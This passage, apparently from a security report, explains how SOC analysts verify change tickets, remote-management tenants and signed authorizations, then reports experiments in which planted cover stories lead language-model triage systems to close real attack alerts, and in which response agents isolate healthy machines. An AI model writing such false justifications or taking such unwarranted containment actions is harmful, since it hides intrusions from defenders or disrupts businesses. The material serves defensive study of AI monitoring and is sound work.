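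Suppose the analyst finds a ticket stating that engineers are moving the file server's data to a new machine. The analyst should open it in the ticket system and read its history, since a screenshot or a copied ticket number may leave out later edits. The history should show who requested the work, who approved it, when they did so, and any later changes.

The requester and the approver should be different people. Two account names don't prove that they are, because one administrator may have both an everyday account and a privileged one. The approver also needs authority over the file server and should have approved the current version of the ticket. If someone added the server to the ticket after the approval, nobody has approved work on it. For a pre-approved routine change, the analyst has to check with the team that schedules the work.

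Calling the approver can reveal an approval that an intruder made through the approver's account. The analyst should ask what work the approver authorized and for which night. An approver who signs dozens of tickets a week may not remember. That isn't a sign of an attack, but it means the approval adds little evidence of authorization beyond the ticket itself.

The analyst should next check whether the system recorded the ticket before the first suspicious event. The planned start time doesn't help, because the requester types it in. If the system recorded the ticket at 2:15 and the program read the credentials at 2:00, no one had approved the work when it began. Emergency repairs can produce the same sequence, so the analyst can keep the alert open until someone other than the engineer has confirmed the emergency.

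A genuine, properly approved ticket covers only the work it describes. The analyst lists the approved actions beside the observed ones and looks for any that appear in only one list. In the file-server case, the ticket might cover copying folders between one and four o'clock. The logs show the copying tool running in that period, but a different program read the stored credentials, which copying folders doesn't normally require. The engineer may have a good explanation, such as a diagnostic tool they forgot to mention, but the credential alert stays open until the analyst has checked it.

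Approved work that never happened is also a warning sign. If a ticket describes a migration but no data moved, the engineers may have postponed it, or someone may have opened the ticket only as cover for other activity.

Defenders make a similar check after a secret test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that they search all their log databases for each of the testers' steps, to find attacks that were logged but not detected. They support their account with evidence such as incident ticket numbers and creation times. The search could also reveal suspicious events that match none of the testers' steps, which would need a separate explanation.

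No SOC has time to phone an approver about every change. Software can check the names, machines and times of all changes against the records, so analysts only need to call about mismatches and about systems where a missed attack would do serious harm. The software should flag a change that has no record as well as one that contradicts its record.

### Approved remote-management software

Markovic reports that Huntress's researchers recommend a quick check for RMM software, which is to ask the security team what tools the organization has approved and what would alert the team to an unapproved one. A list of product names isn't enough, since attackers also use approved products.

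A useful inventory also records which customer account the software belongs to. Vendors give each customer a separate account, often called a tenant, and the installed software usually contains an identifier for that account. Depending on the product, the identifier may be a code in the settings, an enrollment key or the address of the customer's server. The inventory should list it with the product's owner, the machines that should have the software, and how the IT department installs it. The identifier should come from the company's own management console or from the vendor, because one copied from the computer under investigation will always match, even if an intruder installed the software.

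The easiest check is often to look for the computer in the company's RMM console. If the RMM software is running but the console doesn't list the computer, another account probably controls it. A computer also deserves attention if the console shows it as offline while its RMM software is connected. The SCKit attackers could have produced that pattern when they replaced ScreenConnect clients.

A matching tenant doesn't identify the person at the console. The SCKit commands, for example, arrived through providers' own consoles. If the software belongs to an outside provider, the analyst should call the provider on a number from the contract and ask which technician started the session and for which job. The provider should check its session records before answering, because confirming only that it uses the tool wouldn't rule out an attack.

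The inventory needs the same protection as any other record of authorization. If any administrator can add a tool to it, an intruder using an administrator's account may be able to add one too. Each entry should list a named owner who can confirm it and the date its approval expires unless the owner renews it.

### Signed authorizations and tamper-evident logs

A digital signature can make some of these checks automatic. The approver's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text of the authorization, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If somebody changes one character of the text, verification fails. A signed authorization could list the tester, machines, permitted actions, and start and end times in a form that SOC software can compare with an alert.

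A valid signature on an authorization shows that someone used the approver's key and that the text hasn't changed since, but not that the approver was the one who used the key. If anyone logged in to the approver's account can use the key, an intruder in that account can sign an authorization that passes every check. Keeping the key on a separate device that the approver must touch, or requiring a second signature from the system's owner, makes this harder, but neither measure helps if the approver signs without reading the authorization.

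An authorization's signature remains valid after the test ends or the client cancels it, so the SOC's software has to check the end time and a current list of canceled tests. The signer could also put a false date in the document, so an independent service should record when it first received the authorization.

A tamper-evident log can provide an independent record of authorization. In a common design, each entry includes a hash, a short code that software calculates from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so someone else must hold a recent hash for comparison. Investigators could then easily detect a backdated ticket inserted later.

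The log protects entries from later changes, whether or not they were true when written. If an intruder uses an engineer's account to open a ticket on Monday, the log will prove only that the account opened it that day. The log also can't prove that every event reached it, so a period without entries may mean that nothing happened or that recording had stopped.

Neither technology shows that the work stayed within scope. The European Commission's regulation partly addresses this by listing "scope and date kill switches" among the procedures that testers must carry out. It doesn't define the term, but such a switch would presumably stop a testing tool from running on the wrong machine or after the end date. That would limit mistakes by honest testers, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who brings different tools or a tester who turns the switch off.

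To find out what someone did under an authorization, the SOC needs an activity record that the person didn't write. GitLab's red team keeps its own log of techniques, times and source addresses, and the company's endpoint detection software should separately capture the commands the team runs on a laptop. If the software captured a command that isn't in the team's log, the team may have forgotten to record it, or somebody else may have run it.

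## Limiting which alerts a language model may close

No SOC can check every claimed authorization against independent records, so some cover stories will lead the model to label an intrusion "benign". SOCs can limit the damage with a closing policy, a fixed rule outside the model that determines which alerts that verdict can close.

### Canale's closing policy

Canale's closing policy raises the confidence required of a "benign" verdict from 0.7 to 0.9 and requires the alert's risk score to be below 0.9. Any alert that fails either condition goes to an analyst.

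The risk score comes from the detectors, not from the language model. Each suspicious event has a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher if the rule that flagged it seldom fires. When an event arrives, the software updates the score of the person, device or service concerned:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Two events, each with a weight of 0.5, bring the score to 0.75, which is enough to raise an alert. A third brings it to 0.875 and a fourth to about 0.94, at which point the model may no longer close the alert. The score halves every six hours. A convincing excuse in a justification field doesn't lower it, but an intruder who works slowly may be able to keep it low.

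On attacks without cover stories, the policy kept open only 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed, which returned six of the 17 erased attacks to the analysts' queue. It also raised the number of false alarms analysts received from 2.7 to 7.3 a day, compared with 32.7 with no model.

The policy also stopped about half of the cover stories that had succeeded without it. Against flash-lite, the attacking model's success rate after eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%. Against Gemini 4, its success rate after four attempts fell from 17% to 8%, or from four cases to two. Three of the six successful stories that Canale published got past the policy. In those cases, the model assigned at least 90% confidence to a false explanation, and the detectors' findings were not enough to raise the risk score to 0.9.

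### Linked alerts in the complete pipeline

Canale got much better results by filtering alerts before they reach the model. In the complete pipeline, rare and severe alerts, such as those for a program reading credentials, go straight to analysts. So do alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 judges the rest and can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detectors caught 127 of them. Analysts would have seen 102 of those regardless of the model's verdicts. The other 25 depended on the verdicts, and Gemini 4 hid none of them from analysts. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

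Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This is because the pipeline links people, devices and services that appear in the same events. When one of them does something suspicious, 40% of the event's weight also counts against those linked to it. An intruder who steals an engineer's session may therefore set off separate alerts for the engineer, the laptop and the service the intruder reaches. A false justification may appear in only one of these alerts, but the model would have to close all of them to hide the attack.

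In the first of the three periods, when Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from this linked system, 67% of all attacks still reached analysts. When it reviewed alerts from a simpler system that scored each person or device separately, 37% did, for the same number of false alarms. Part of the gap arose because the linked system detected more attacks to begin with, 67% against 53%. The rest arose because Gemini 4 dismissed alerts for nearly a third of the attacks that the simpler system had caught, but for none of those that the linked system had caught.

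Linked alerts also make more work for analysts, who in a separate set of runs had to open 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 without the links. Canale suggests merging related alerts into one incident but did not test this. Merging would save time, but if the model could then close the whole incident with a single verdict, the intruder would again need to fool it only once.

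Canale also tried cover stories on the complete pipeline. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field the intruder could write to. Canale's attacking model targeted seven of these, with four rounds of feedback, and did not get all the alerts closed for any of them. Its cover stories twice led Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert for the same attack remained each time. The eighth attack had a single alert, which Gemini 4 kept open in the original run but closed when Canale resubmitted it without a cover story.

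Seven attempts are too few to show that the pipeline is safe. If a third of such attacks normally succeeded, there would still be about a 6% chance of seven failures in a row. The earlier result of zero was partly luck. Canale then generated three new periods after fixing the pipeline's settings, and the model dismissed four of the 128 attacks that the detectors had caught, even without an adaptive attacker.

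The policy also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. In the first three periods, the detectors caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the rules for, but only 17% of other attacks.

### Stated confidence is a weak safeguard

Canale also replaced Gemini 4 with small models trained for triage. Every training example gave a confidence of 0.9, so these models learned to report 0.9 on every answer. That always satisfied the policy's first condition, so only the risk score could stop them from closing an alert. Raising the required confidence to 0.91 would have stopped them from closing any alerts.

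| Model judging the remaining alerts | Attacks erased, out of 25 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained once on the examples | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same model, then rewarded for correct verdicts | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained twice on the examples | 0 | 10.2 |

The last model erased nothing because it closed few alerts, not because its confidence meant anything. It still reported 0.9 every time.

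Models that vary their stated confidence aren't necessarily reliable either. The Brier score, a common measure of reliability, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

A threshold of 0.9 may be too low even if the score is accurate, because it allows a 10% chance of attack. By the rule in the earlier worked example, closing an alert at that level makes sense only if missing an attack is no worse than doing ten reviews. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a similar rule. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that rule would escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. The rule depends on first correcting the model's scores against known outcomes.

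Canale recommends, but did not test, a similar correction that uses the probability the model assigns to its verdict instead of the number it writes in its answer. This should help with ordinary alerts. It may not help much against cover stories, because a good story raises the model's confidence for the wrong reason, and past alerts that lack such stories can't be used to measure how often that happens.

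### Cross-examination by other models

Another safeguard is to have a second model challenge the first. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, one model investigates the alert, gives a verdict and cites its evidence. A second receives the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, and checks for contradictions or gaps. A third then decides or requests another round of searches.

In the worked example, an email account logged in successfully seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The investigator called this an attack because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The challenger replied that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that the records showed no failed logins and no logins from external addresses. The judge correctly closed the alert.

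The judge overruled the investigator on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, correctly changing "attack" to "benign" each time. It never reversed a wrong dismissal, so the low rate of missed attacks must have come from the investigator. The investigator's instructions described dismissal as the riskier decision and told it to try other searches when the first ones found nothing.

A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, points the same way. The counts here follow from the published percentages.

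| Models used | Attacks caught, out of 54 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger, with the challenger deciding | 51 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

With the challenger added to the investigator and judge, the system raised three fewer false alarms but missed two more attacks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Tsegai and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the challenger itself. The clearest result was that a separate judge made better decisions than the challenger did.

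An intruder could plausibly plant evidence to exploit the same step that corrected the false alarm. An intruder with a stolen password, working from a computer inside the company, could also log in seven times without a failure. If the intruder had planted a ticket about moving mailboxes that night, the challenger would have had a document to cite as well. The challenger checks whether the investigator's claims appear in the collected evidence, which would include the forged ticket.

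The challenger might instead notice that nobody had verified the ticket. It has instructions to be stricter about dismissals, and it can point out missing evidence, which may lead the judge to order more searches. With GPT-4.1, however, the judge never ordered a second round. No one has tested the system with planted benign evidence. The system also had no access to change records, which Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding. They acknowledge that manipulated evidence could lead the system to wrong decisions.

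Research on debates between models gives some reason for doubt. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that debates among three honest models were vulnerable to false information when some of the models had read a false passage beforehand. The group held up better when only one model had read it, but only because the other two diluted its influence, not because they corrected its mistake. In a SOC where every model reads the same forged ticket, there would be no unexposed majority to dilute its influence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) also cautions that the successes of earlier debate systems don't imply that debate helps when all the models depend on the same limited evidence. A challenger would probably be more useful if it could look up a record that the intruder can't write to.

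### Fixing the severity instead of filtering the text

*StateFence* puts the fixed rule after the model's answer. It identifies the part of each task that an intruder would most want to change, and protects that part:

- in triage, the severity label
- in an incident summary, the account of what happened
- in a recommended response, the list of actions
- in a search for indicators of compromise, such as malicious addresses and file hashes, the list of indicators

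The system has two handwritten triage rules. One sets the severity to critical if trusted evidence shows a global administrator logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins, and there are also signs of access to mail, files or login tokens. The other sets it to high for certain suspicious commands on a finance computer. A note describing the activity as maintenance can't override either rule.

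The experiment ran 64 attacked triage cases on each of four models. The models gave the wrong severity in 27% to 56% of cases with no defense, and in 5% to 12.5% with the full system. Those figures include mistakes that the models would have made without the planted text. Among cases that a model got right without that text, the failure rate fell from 19–25% to 2–6%. Most of the improvement came from the severity rules, since filtering alone had made triage worse.

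Filtering helped with summaries and responses but hurt when the task was to list indicators. Analysts need suspicious strings for that task, and the broad filter deleted many of them. With it, the models succeeded in only 39% to 58% of cases, compared with 91% to 98% when the system preserved possible indicators.

The severity rules work only for situations that someone anticipated. They match specific phrases and rely on other software to label which evidence is trusted. If that software trusted every ticket, it would trust a forged one too. *StateFence* includes only four triage cases written with the defense in mind, some of which present the abuse of an administrator's access as maintenance. The model got three right without the rules and all four with them. One more correct answer is weak evidence of how well the rules would work against an intruder who studies them and chooses an attack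 they don't cover.

### The cost of distrust

A model that rejects harmless explanations can also do damage, especially if it has permission to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on responding to simulated intrusions that began with a phishing email and moved towards stealing data. The models could read logs and emails, isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents of up to 15 steps.

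Barnes's false-positive rate is the share of incidents in which the model took at least one wrong containment action, such as isolating a healthy computer. It ranged from 45% to 82.5%. The last column below is calculated from the other two and excludes incidents in which the model contained nothing.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of containment incidents with a wrong action |
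|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for longest before acting, but much of its lower rate of wrong containment came from acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 cases, even though every incident was a real attack that called for containment. When it did act, it made a wrong move about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. The scoring penalized wrong containment but not a failure to contain, so readers can't tell from a model's total score which of the two mistakes did more harm.

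When the models acted, they found the real threat, but they also acted against innocent machines and accounts. Only 38% to 54% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. Every incident included planted instructions, so manipulation may have caused some of the wrong actions. Barnes ran no version without them, so the rates don't measure how suspicious the models would otherwise be. With 40 incidents per model, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

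Needless containment is worse than needless review because isolating the wrong server can stop a business from working, while a review takes up an analyst's time. A SOC that distrusts its model's "benign" verdicts therefore shouldn't respond by letting the model act freely on its "malicious" ones. *StateFence* blocks the riskiest actions unless the model cites at least two sources, but it doesn't check that the sources support the action.

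Canale measured the effects of automatic containment in the simulated company. When a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 immediately isolated the person or machine, contained attacks typically lasted 8.9 minutes, and analysts did six reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, contained attacks typically lasted 28.7 minutes and analysts did 76 reviews a day, but they contained 32 attacks instead of 17. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

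Sending more alerts to people is safer, but it is less worthwhile when attacks are rare. In the first test of Canale's closing policy, analysts reviewed about seven extra false alarms over a day and a half and recovered six erased attacks, which was well worth the effort. But that simulated company of 200 people suffered about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the false alarms stayed the same, each recovered attack would require about 117 extra reviews. A SOC that considers a missed attack as bad as 100 reviews would then be slightly better off without the policy on ordinary machines. The policy would still be worthwhile for a server that holds administrators' credentials, where a missed attack could do far more harm.
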